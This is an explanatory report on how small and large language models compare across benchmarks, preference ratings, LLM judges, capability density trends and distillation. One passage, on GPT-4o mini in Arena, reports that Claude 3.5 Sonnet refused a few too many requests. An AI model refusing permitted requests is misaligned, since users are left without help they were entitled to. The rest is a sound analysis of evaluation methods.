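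According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), scores on six of the 11 Prize tasks rose again when researchers tested still larger models. When the prompt included one worked example, scores on all 11 tasks either stayed level across sizes or fell and then recovered. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, scores on many of the tasks rose with model size. The Prize tasks therefore show that models in a particular range of sizes can share a weakness, but not that the weakness gets worse indefinitely as models grow.

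### The brevity study

The Prize tasks were designed to trip up large models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for cases in ordinary benchmarks where small models beat larger ones, using 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and 1,485 problems from five tests. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points, with an average lead of 28 points. The large models were ahead on 715 problems.

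Hakim attributes the reversals to large models writing too much. Hakim reran seven models on the 115 problems with a prompt that required a short answer. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, the small models' fell by 3 points, and the gap shrank from 44 points to 15. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that the ordinary prompts hid it.

Many of the 115 reversals could be due to chance. Hakim's list of models includes 19 small models and only 4 large ones. Suppose every small model has a 70% chance of solving any problem and every large model has an 85% chance, independently of the others. The small models would still lead by more than 5 points on about 15% of problems, with an average lead of 20 points on those problems. Hakim also gives the group sizes as 10 and 11, and with those sizes the share would be about 16% and the average lead 13 points.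 These figures are rough because real models tend to fail on the same problems. But reversals on 7.7% of problems would be unsurprising even if no problem were truly harder for large models.

The actual lead of 28 points is larger than luck alone produces in this example. But the four large models are all versions of Llama, so a problem that suits Llama badly would count as hard for large models. One of the four is also a base model without post-training. Hakim's significance tests don't settle the matter, because they use the same problems that Hakim selected for their gaps. A better test would choose the problems with one set of models and measure the gap with another.

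The selection of problems also affects the short-answer experiment. Hakim had picked problems on which the large models did unusually badly and the small ones unusually well, so almost any change of prompt should have moved both groups back towards their normal scores. A third prompt, which asked for the answer with no reasoning, also raised the large models' accuracy, to 61.7%. The experiment had no prompt that differed as much from the original without asking for brevity.

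Output limits explain less. Hakim stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which would hurt models that write long answers, but the large models' median answer was only 197 tokens, so the limit probably cut off few of their answers.

The format of the answers is a more likely cause. A program searched each reply for a letter or a number and marked the reply wrong if it found none. The ordinary prompt for multiple-choice questions contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the short-answer prompt asked for the letter. A large model that explained the right option without naming its letter would therefore be marked wrong under the ordinary prompt but right under the short-answer prompt. Hakim checked 200 random replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but the program's errors could be concentrated in the 115 selected problems.

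The results on individual tests fit this explanation. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, the small models' lead fell from 71 points to 19 with the short-answer prompt. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the lead stayed at about 24 points. The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and on a set of science questions, but those results come from only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim didn't try the short-answer prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have made the large models miss some questions they had originally got right.

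## How exam formats and preference votes change the apparent gap

Results on Hakim's 115 problems suggest that the way answers are marked can make large models look worse than small ones. Marking can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction, and the two most familiar measures of quality, multiple-choice exams and preference votes, are both prone to this. A multiple-choice exam lets a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, and a person choosing between two answers may not notice that the better-looking one is wrong.

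### Six pairs of models on medical exams

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The questions from MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA come from American and Indian medical exams, and those from MedBullets are clinical cases written for exam revision. The PubMedQA questions are about whether a study's abstract supports a claim, and the answer is always yes, no or maybe.

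The larger models led by 8.7 points on average, but the lead ranged from 1.3 points on PubMedQA to 13.4 on MedBullets. Much of that variation comes from easy questions. All twelve models answered the same 1,448 questions (47.1%) correctly and missed the same 107 (3.5%). These questions don't contribute to the gap, so the whole lead comes from the other 1,521. The last column of the table recalculates each lead using only those 1,521 questions.

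| Test | Questions | Solved by all 12 models | Missed by all 12 | Lead of larger models | Lead on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 52% | 1% | 8.8 | 18.9 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 10.8 | 19.4 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 33% | 2% | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57% | 8% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| All four | 3,076 | 47% | 3% | 8.7 | 17.6 |

On the first three tests, the larger models lead by 19 or 20 points on questions where the models disagree. The licensing exam shows a smaller overall lead than MedBullets mainly because more of its questions are too easy to distinguish the models. Such a saturated test still ranks the models correctly, but it understates the gap between them on difficult questions.

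On PubMedQA, larger models' lead stays small even on the disputed questions. Each question comes with the abstract, so a model needs much less stored knowledge. Some questions also depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", and a larger model has no obvious advantage in guessing which.

The pairs are an imperfect test of size. OpenAI and Alibaba don't disclose the sizes of their larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus. When Nananukul and Kejriwal replaced them with GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.5 35B, whose sizes are public, the average lead fell from 8.7 points to 7.2. DeepSeek's "small" model, V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active), more than most of the large models in earlier sections. It tied with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion (49 billion active).

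Some of the larger models' 8.7-point average lead probably reflects newer training. Three developers (DeepSeek, Mistral and Google) released both models in the same month, and their larger models led by 5.7 points on average. In the other three pairs, the larger model was 3 to 11 months newer and led by an average of 11.7 points. Three pairs in each group are too few to settle the question.

In most pairs, which small model was used mattered more than whether the model was small or large. On MedQA-USMLE, Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, released 20 months earlier, scored 67.5%.

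### The same questions without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. They left out PubMedQA, where hiding "yes, no or maybe" changes nothing. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the official one. Average accuracy on the remaining 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 points to 13.4.

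| Smaller and larger model | Total parameters, in billions | Lead with options | Lead without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21, undisclosed | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 284, 1,600 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.7 Plus | 9, undisclosed | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 8, 400 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 8, 675 | 12.3 | 15.9 |
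| MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 4, 27 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| Average | | 10.1 | 13.4 |

Multiple-choice options hide part of the gap between models, even if the models only guess when they don't know the answer. A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so any difference in knowledge shrinks by a quarter. A 13.4-point lead would become a 10.1-point lead, which matches the observed result.

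The match is a coincidence, though, because the models did much better than guessing. The smaller models averaged 44% without options and 77% with them. If they still got right every question they could answer without options, they must have picked the right option on 59% of the others, where guessing would give 25%. By the same calculation, the larger models did so on 70%. Questions with options therefore also test the ability to recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones, and the larger models are better at that too. If they had been no better at it than the smaller models, their lead with options would have shrunk to between 5 and 6 points.

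Whether the gap grew when the answer options were removed depends on how it is measured. In points, it widened in all six pairs. But the smaller models made 1.8 times as many errors as the larger ones with options and only 1.3 times as many without, because removing the options led all the models to make many more errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that the widening doesn't hold on the odds scale, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers. The result also rests on six pairs, and under a strict correction for the number of tests they ran, the probability of seeing such a widening by chance rises from 2.5% to 6.8%, just over the usual 5% limit.

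Less reasoning may also explain some of the 31-point fall in accuracy without the answer options, since most models used far fewer tokens in that condition. Qwen3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options, counting the prompt, and about 530 without them. It ran in its reasoning mode with the options and evidently reasoned far less without them. Its pair shows by far the largest widening of the gap. Excluding that pair, the larger models' lead grows from 10.8 points with the options to 13.2 without them.

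Large models also score higher when given answer options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science (2026)* tested frontier models on the same calculations with and without options, and the options raised their scores by 30 to 45 points. Correcting for lucky guesses and faulty answer keys reduced the gain to 12 to 27 points. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation (2025)*, scores on seemingly saturated tests drop considerably when models have to write their own answers, and the ranking of the leading models changes.

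Multiple-choice options don't always favour the smaller model. On Greek school exams in *Pass or Fail? (2026)*, Qwen3 32B did better in some subjects when it wrote its own answers than when it picked from a list, possibly because it reasoned well but matched its conclusion to the options badly. KriKri, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to Greek, beat Qwen3 32B on the multiple-choice questions about the Greek language. Giving KriKri and another 8-billion-parameter model five worked examples before the questions raised their multiple-choice scores by about 7 points on one set of exams. Small models may therefore lose some marks on these tests because they mishandle the format.

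### Whether the models had seen the questions before

All four medical tests are public, and a larger model can store more text, so some of its lead could come from memorizing the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a question that tested the same knowledge in 26.8% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

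The options alone often reveal a question's subject, so a successful reconstruction is less suspicious than it looks. Four names of heart drugs, for instance, narrow down the question considerably. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 of the successful reconstructions and both times judged that the model that produced them could have inferred 107 from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

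In a stricter check, models had to write the second half of each of 180 questions after being given the first half. Naming the test a question came from made little difference. The models' endings matched the original nearly word for word in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the test and in 4 of 2,160 when it didn't.

Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and 14.5 points higher when the questions had no answer options. But that association disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question, which suggests that some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. In all six pairs, the larger model's reconstruction rate was lower than usual on the questions that only it solved, by 6.5 points on average. Memorised questions therefore seem to explain little of the larger models' lead.

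### How a preference rating works

Most chat requests have no official answer, so researchers often measure which replies people prefer instead. The best-known source of these votes is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the names don't count towards the public ranking.

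Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes that A wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ratings are fitted to all the votes at once, so two models can be compared even if they never met. A model that leads by D points should win a share of the votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 50-point lead therefore means winning about 57% of the votes, with the lower-rated model still winning 43%. A lead of 10 points means about 51%, 100 points 64%, and 200 points 76%.

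The mix of requests affects a rating much as easy questions affect an exam score. Suppose a large model wins 64% of votes on hard requests but only 50% on easy ones, where both replies are fine. If the two are equally common, it wins 57% overall, and its 100-point lead on hard requests becomes a 50-point lead in the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a separate ranking for expert-level requests, which make up 5.5% of the total and separate models more sharply.

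Preference votes also don't reflect errors that voters miss. Suppose a large model answers 95% of factual requests correctly and a small one answers 80%, so the small one makes four times as many errors. Suppose also that voters pick the correct reply when they notice an error and otherwise choose at random. If they notice every error, the large model wins 57.5% of votes and leads by about 52 Elo points. If they notice a third of the errors, it wins 52.5% and leads by about 17. If they notice a third but prefer the small model's layout 55% of the time when they notice none, the small model leads by about 15.

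Preference votes reflect things that an exam doesn't measure, such as whether a reply is clear, has the right tone and addresses what the person wanted. These are part of response quality, and a small model can be good at them, but a rating combines them with accuracy in a single number.

### Imitation models

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had published. They then asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without telling them which was which.

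The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That share, which includes ties, is high for a 13-billion-parameter model. But imitation brought little or no improvement over the original small model on tests of factual questions, exam knowledge and programming, and training on more conversations sometimes lowered the scores.

One example shows how both results can be true. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's reply was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. A rater without training in the subject would have had to look up each point to tell which reply was more accurate.

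The choice of requests probably also made the small models look better. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming requests because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. This removed a subject the small models did badly on.

Using a larger base model helped much more than adding conversations. Scores on the automatic tests rose steadily with model size, as did the ratings. Imitation did work on narrow tasks. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on those questions. Both findings fit the later evidence on fine-tuning. The measured size of the gap is out of date because the models are old and their training was crude by current standards, but raters still can't mark down errors they don't notice.

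### Length, lists and GPT-4o mini

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that it presented as smaller than GPT-4o. The model reached the top of the Arena ranking almost immediately, which many people who used these models for difficult work thought was absurd. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines some of GPT-4o mini's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds two main differences. GPT-4o mini used many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused a few too many requests. In this account, the votes reflected style and willingness to comply, and most visitors' requests weren't hard enough to show what the stronger models could do.

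The following month, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used the votes to test the complaint about style. They added each reply's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the rating formula, which then estimates the effect of length and formatting on votes separately from the effect of the model that wrote the reply. They measured length as the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference and 520 against 500 as almost none.

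Length had the largest effect of the four. After controlling for style, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose substantially. A good part of the small model's lead had evidently come from presentation.

The correction can go too far. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more often right, and the formula would count some of that advantage as an effect of length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this, and hope to run randomised trials that measure the effects of length and formatting directly. Another ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also corrects for how long a reply takes to load. That correction probably matters for small models, which usually respond faster.

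Developers can also influence ratings by choosing which test results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* reports that a few companies tried many private versions of a model on Arena and could withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a typical error of 10 points, the top-rated version would look about 20 points better than it is, purely by luck. Some current gaps between a developer's small and large models are about that size.

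The same study estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that even limited extra data could raise performance on a test drawn from Arena by up to 112% in relative terms. A company with that data can train a small model to write what Arena visitors like. Arena still tests unreleased models under codenames, but since September 2025 it has labelled their scores "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released versions.

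### Small and large models in the current ranking

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Larger models rank higher within every family in this table, but the gap between one size and the next varies a lot.

| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113th | mini: 187th | nano: 247th |
| GPT-4.1 | 152nd | mini: 197th | nano: 269th |
| Gemma 3 | 27B: 211th | 12B: 244th | 4B: 295th |
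| Granite 4.2 | 30B: 246th | 8B: 304th | 3B: 305th |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B: 252nd | 70B: 300th | 8B: 354th |

Models far apart in rank can have similar ratings, since dozens of models can sit within a few points of one another. Where ratings are available, the gaps in votes are small. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated 1,458, and V4 Flash, which has less than a fifth as many parameters, is rated 1,436. Under the rating formula, people would choose the larger model about 53% of the time. The Pro version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 leads the Flash version by 33 points, so people would choose it about 55% of the time.

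These near-ties aren't necessarily misleading. The two DeepSeek models also tied on the medical questions. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the 31-billion-parameter model led the 26-billion mixture-of-experts model by 11 points in preference rating in April 2026, and their AIME scores were also close, at 89.2% and 88.3%. The 4-billion version scored 42.5% on AIME, but the comparison gives no preference rating for it, so it is unclear whether voters would have seen a gap that wide.

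OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models are a better test because they differ on exams. Google DeepMind lists GPT-OSS 120B at 1,354, and Arena listed GPT-OSS 20B at 1,317 on a different date. The 37-point gap is therefore approximate, but it implies that the smaller model would win about 45% of votes between them. In Lin and Huang's comparison, the two models scored 44% and 66% on graduate-level chemistry questions. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot such questions, and few voters could judge the answers.

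GPT-4o mini has dropped to 277th, 41 places below the first version of GPT-4o and 38 below the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model grade them. Nananukul and Kejriwal list known biases in these judges. An answer's length, position on the page and presentation can affect its score, and a judge may favour text that it or a similar model wrote. That last bias could matter when comparing small and large models, because developers often distil small models from larger ones. A small model that copies the judge's style might get a higher score than its answers deserve.

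People have some of the same weaknesses. When Arena began inserting side-by-side comparisons into ordinary conversations in 2026, it found that voters favoured the reply on the left. It added a term to the formula to cancel the effect.

A model judge may also miss what people miss. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the imitation models, its ratings, like the crowd workers', rose as the base model grew but hardly changed as the number of training conversations increased.

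A lenient judge narrows the gap in the same way as answer options do. Suppose a small model is right 44% of the time and a large one 58%. A judge that also passes a fifth of the wrong answers would score them at 55% and 66%, narrowing the gap from 14 points to 11. Judges have been lenient in practice. The one that Kutomanov describes passed three times as many replies as a program did, and the one in *Pass or Fail?* was sometimes lenient towards wrong answers.

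Giving the judge an official answer to compare with makes its task much easier. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, this method was significantly more accurate than having a judge decide without an official answer, and also better than many kinds of multiple choice. Nananukul and Kejriwal used the same approach with an Anthropic model as the judge, and they tested no Anthropic models. The judge accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one.

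For the harder cases, a veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. Finding no clear mistake in 50 verdicts is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The veterinarian also saw each verdict and the judge's reason for it before giving an opinion, which makes agreement more likely than in a blind review.

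## How newer training narrows the gap

Qwen3.5 9B scores 24 points higher than the older Llama 3.1 8B on the American medical licensing exam, which suggests that developers have learned to get more out of a given number of parameters. The rate of improvement depends heavily on the task. The fastest published estimate is that the model size needed for a given score halves every three to four months, but on obscure facts there is no detectable improvement.

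### Capability density

Capability density is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2024, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train reference models of several sizes with the same methods, and set their density to 1.
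2. Fit a formula that gives a reference model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training text.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss into a test score.
4. Run both formulas backwards. The new model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size of the matching reference model.

This example uses the corrected Chinchilla formula and an invented test of medium difficulty in place of the two fits. On that test, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters scored 36%, 80% and 90%. Suppose a new model with 2 billion parameters scores 80%, which corresponds to a loss of 2.014. Subtracting the floor (1.817) and the data term for 10 trillion tokens (0.037) leaves a size term of 0.160, the same as for a model with 10 billion parameters. The new model's density is therefore 10/2, or 5.

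Xiao and colleagues tested 29 base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, maths and programming, and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. They put the density of the first Llama, released in February 2023, below 0.1, and that of two 2024 models, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B, at about 3. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025. Its doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

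If the size needed for a given score halves every 3.3 months, it shrinks by a factor of 2^(12/3.3), or about 12, in a year. The table projects the size needed for a score that takes 100 billion parameters today. The last row uses a slower rate, based on the Qwen Team's report that Qwen3's dense base models matched Qwen2.5 models about twice their size that were released seven months earlier.

| Doubling time | Size needed after one year | After two years |
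|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 8 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 3.5 months | 9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 7 months | 30 billion | 9 billion |

### How far to trust the trend

Xiao and colleagues fitted their line only to the densest models at each date. The highest density can rise just because more developers are trying, even if the typical model is no better. They found that density on MMLU grew about 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, and they partly credit the larger number of good small open models, which would raise the highest density in this way. The trend is therefore a poor guide to small models in general, though this matters little to someone who always uses the best one.

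The choice of benchmark also matters, especially when scores are near the ceiling. On the invented test, a score of 88% corresponds to a reference model with about 39 billion parameters and a score of 90% to one with about 88 billion, so two extra points would more than double a model's density.

Those two points could come from contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training text. Xiao and colleagues left out post-trained models because their training examples may resemble the test questions, but acknowledged that many developers mix similar examples into pretraining. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested this by adding the MATH test to the pretraining text of small models. One copy took the models past the limit that a scaling law sets for clean training with unlimited computation. No reference model could match such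 a score, so the contaminated model would have no finite density. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

The effect of contamination on released models is less clear. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older maths test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The older test might have leaked to all 90 models, which this check can't detect.

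### No gain on obscure facts

The trend can also be tested on facts. Li combined the results of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, in one formula:

score = constant + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months since January 2024

Doubling the number of parameters adds about 4.5 points to the score. If density doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year. The measured monthly gain at a fixed size, c, was 0.13 points, with a 95% range from −0.04 to 0.33.

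This result is more robust than Li's estimates of the size of closed models. The two outside researchers who found the scoring error in the first version also reran this test on the 96 models it then covered. They ran it with and without the error, with separate terms for each developer and each model family, and without the open models that Li had used to sort the questions. In every run, the trend was within 0.4 points a month of zero.

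This result shows that the density law doesn't extend to recall. Li goes too far in calling the result a falsification of the law, because Xiao and colleagues measured density on benchmarks of general ability, not on recall of facts such as when museums were founded. The test could also hide a small gain in stored knowledge if newer models decline to answer more often.

Li ran the same calculation on scores that developers had published for four standard tests:

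| Test | Open models | Gain per month at fixed size | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 | 10 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

We would expect this order if new training improved reasoning and left recall unchanged. The SimpleQA row has only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish. A gain of 24 points a year can't last long on a 100-point scale.

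### Why skills may compress when facts do not

Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can make procedures and language more compact, but storing an arbitrary year still takes roughly 9 bits.

Storing skills in fewer parameters would free some space for facts, but not much. If a model used half its parameters for facts and half for skills, and a new method halved the parameters needed for skills, the space for facts would grow by 50%. Li's scores rise by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so this would add about 2.8 points. Even if skills took no space, the space for facts would only double, adding 4.8 points. The even split is hypothetical, but a one-time gain of a few points would be hard to see in Li's data.

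Post-training also appears to improve what a model can do much more than what it knows. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models with the same pretraining computation. The base models scored close to the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard maths and instruction following.

### More text for each parameter

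Part of the gain in density comes from training small models on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below come from *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
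| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training text to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

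Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, attributes the shift to smaller models mainly to cost. Demand for AI products rose sharply after ChatGPT, and developers began to spend much more on running models. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so it can be worth training one beyond the Chinchilla ratio. The case is stronger for models that reason at length, because they write many more tokens per answer.

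The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of more training text. Going from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.034 at any model size. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches one with about 340 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion, so its density is almost five times as high. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same extra text helps only as much as growing to 13 billion parameters, which is less than a doubling. At 15 trillion tokens, limited text adds only 0.032 to the loss, so even unlimited text could lower it by only about as much again.

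Density counts only parameters, so it leaves out the computation used in this training. Qwen2.5 32B has half as many parameters as LLaMA 65B, but its pretraining took about six times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues grouped models by pretraining computation and found that the best scores on hard maths rose mainly among models trained with a lot of it, with little sign of improvement among those trained with less. A modern small model can do well on maths partly because its pretraining used a large amount of computation.

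### Better text

Developers also choose and rewrite training text more carefully. They filter web pages by scoring them for quality and training only on the better ones. They also use synthetic data, which is text written by a model, including rephrased web pages. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post that argues for such work, reports that models make about eight times as much progress per token on a filtered collection called FineWeb-Edu and train 7.7 times as fast on a rephrased one called BeyondWeb. It also reports that OLMo 3, from the research institute AI2, matched Qwen3 32B with about a sixth as many training tokens.

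These are savings in training, so they don't directly measure how much smaller a model can be. They are broadly in line with the experiments by Patel and Han, in which newer text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have.

Cleaner text should also help models learn facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, surrounding each useful token with seven junk tokens cut the storage of rare facts by a factor of 20. But Li found no gain in recall over the years in which filtering improved. One possible reason is that a filter for educational pages also discards many of the dull pages that mention obscure museums and bridges.

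### Distillation

The simplest way to distil a strong "teacher" model into a smaller "student" has three steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems.
2. The teacher answers them, often writing out its reasoning, and the developer may discard answers that a program can show are wrong.
3. The student trains on the remaining answers as if they were ordinary text.

A richer form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, so the student learns to correct its own mistakes.

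The clearest measured gain comes from distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Qwen2.5 32B distilled from its much larger reasoning model, R1. In scores collected by Epoch AI, the distilled version improved on the original from 47% to 62% on GPQA, but only from 70% to 74% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the gain comes from the distilled model reasoning at length, which takes more computation for each answer. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 64% to 74% on MMLU-Pro, so distillation can also help on a test that mixes knowledge with reasoning.

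Other gains are small. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used distillation during pretraining. In one set-up, with a teacher of 0.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, the student's accuracy on standard tests rose by 0.7% and its prediction of text from other sources improved by 1.6%. Its prediction of the kind of text used in training became slightly worse. Xiao and colleagues also measured five models that developers had made by shrinking or distilling larger ones. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than the model it came from. They suspect the others hadn't trained for long enough.

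### What distillation leaves behind

A higher score after distillation doesn't show what a student model has learned. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possibilities: the student gained missing information, learned to use what it already knew, or changed its style of answering without learning much from the teacher's judgement.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests the transfer of facts and skills separately. The student knows one set of facts and can combine them in simple chains, but it lacks a second set and can't combine facts in branching trees. Four teachers start from this same student, so model size can't explain the differences between them. One has learned the missing facts, one the branching skill, one both, and one neither. With Qwen3 4B, the fact teacher scored 100% on the missing facts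 and 0.6% on new branching problems, while the skill teacher scored 0% and 100%. Distillation passed the skill to the student but not the facts.

The survey adds an important qualification, which concerns how training measures the difference between the two models. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, there are two common measures, each a sum over all possible tokens:

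- forward: p × log(p/q)
- reverse: q × log(q/p)

If the teacher gives the correct year a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.1%, the forward measure has a large term for that year, so training pushes the student strongly towards it. In the reverse measure, the push on each token is proportional to the student's own probability, so training barely affects an answer to which the student gives almost no probability. The reverse measure therefore works well for skills whose pieces the student already has, but badly for facts that are new to it. In the experiments that the survey describes, the forward measure improved the transfer of facts, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on facts, but its usual reverse form does so poorly.

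Students may also pick up little of what their teachers have memorised word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher had memorised 1,955 training examples that a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, under 1%, although it predicted new text better than the fine-tuned model did. An earlier study of machine translation found that students usually do inherit their teacher's memorised examples, so the result depends on the method.

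Some specific content, including mistakes, does seem to pass between models. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both answered wrongly. Models from different developers almost never agreed on a wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models 36% to 50% of the time. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained ERNIE on a mixture of other models' outputs.

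None of this removes the storage limit. Even with a perfect transfer method, a small student model could store only some of its teacher's facts.

### The delay on a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on one consumer graphics card take to match the world's best model from an earlier date. The best card then, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and could hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The limit for the previous card was about 28 billion. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best scores of models within the limit and another through the best scores of any model, then averaged the time between the lines.

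| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA | 7.4 months |
| Arena preference rating | 12.4 months |

The index in the first row includes the tests in the next two, so the first row isn't independent of them. The Arena delay is the longest, at 12.4 months, but the top rating was rising by only about 80 points a year, so the delay corresponds to a gap of about 83 points. With that gap, the best model would win 62% of votes. The small models' ratings were rising faster, by 125 points a year.

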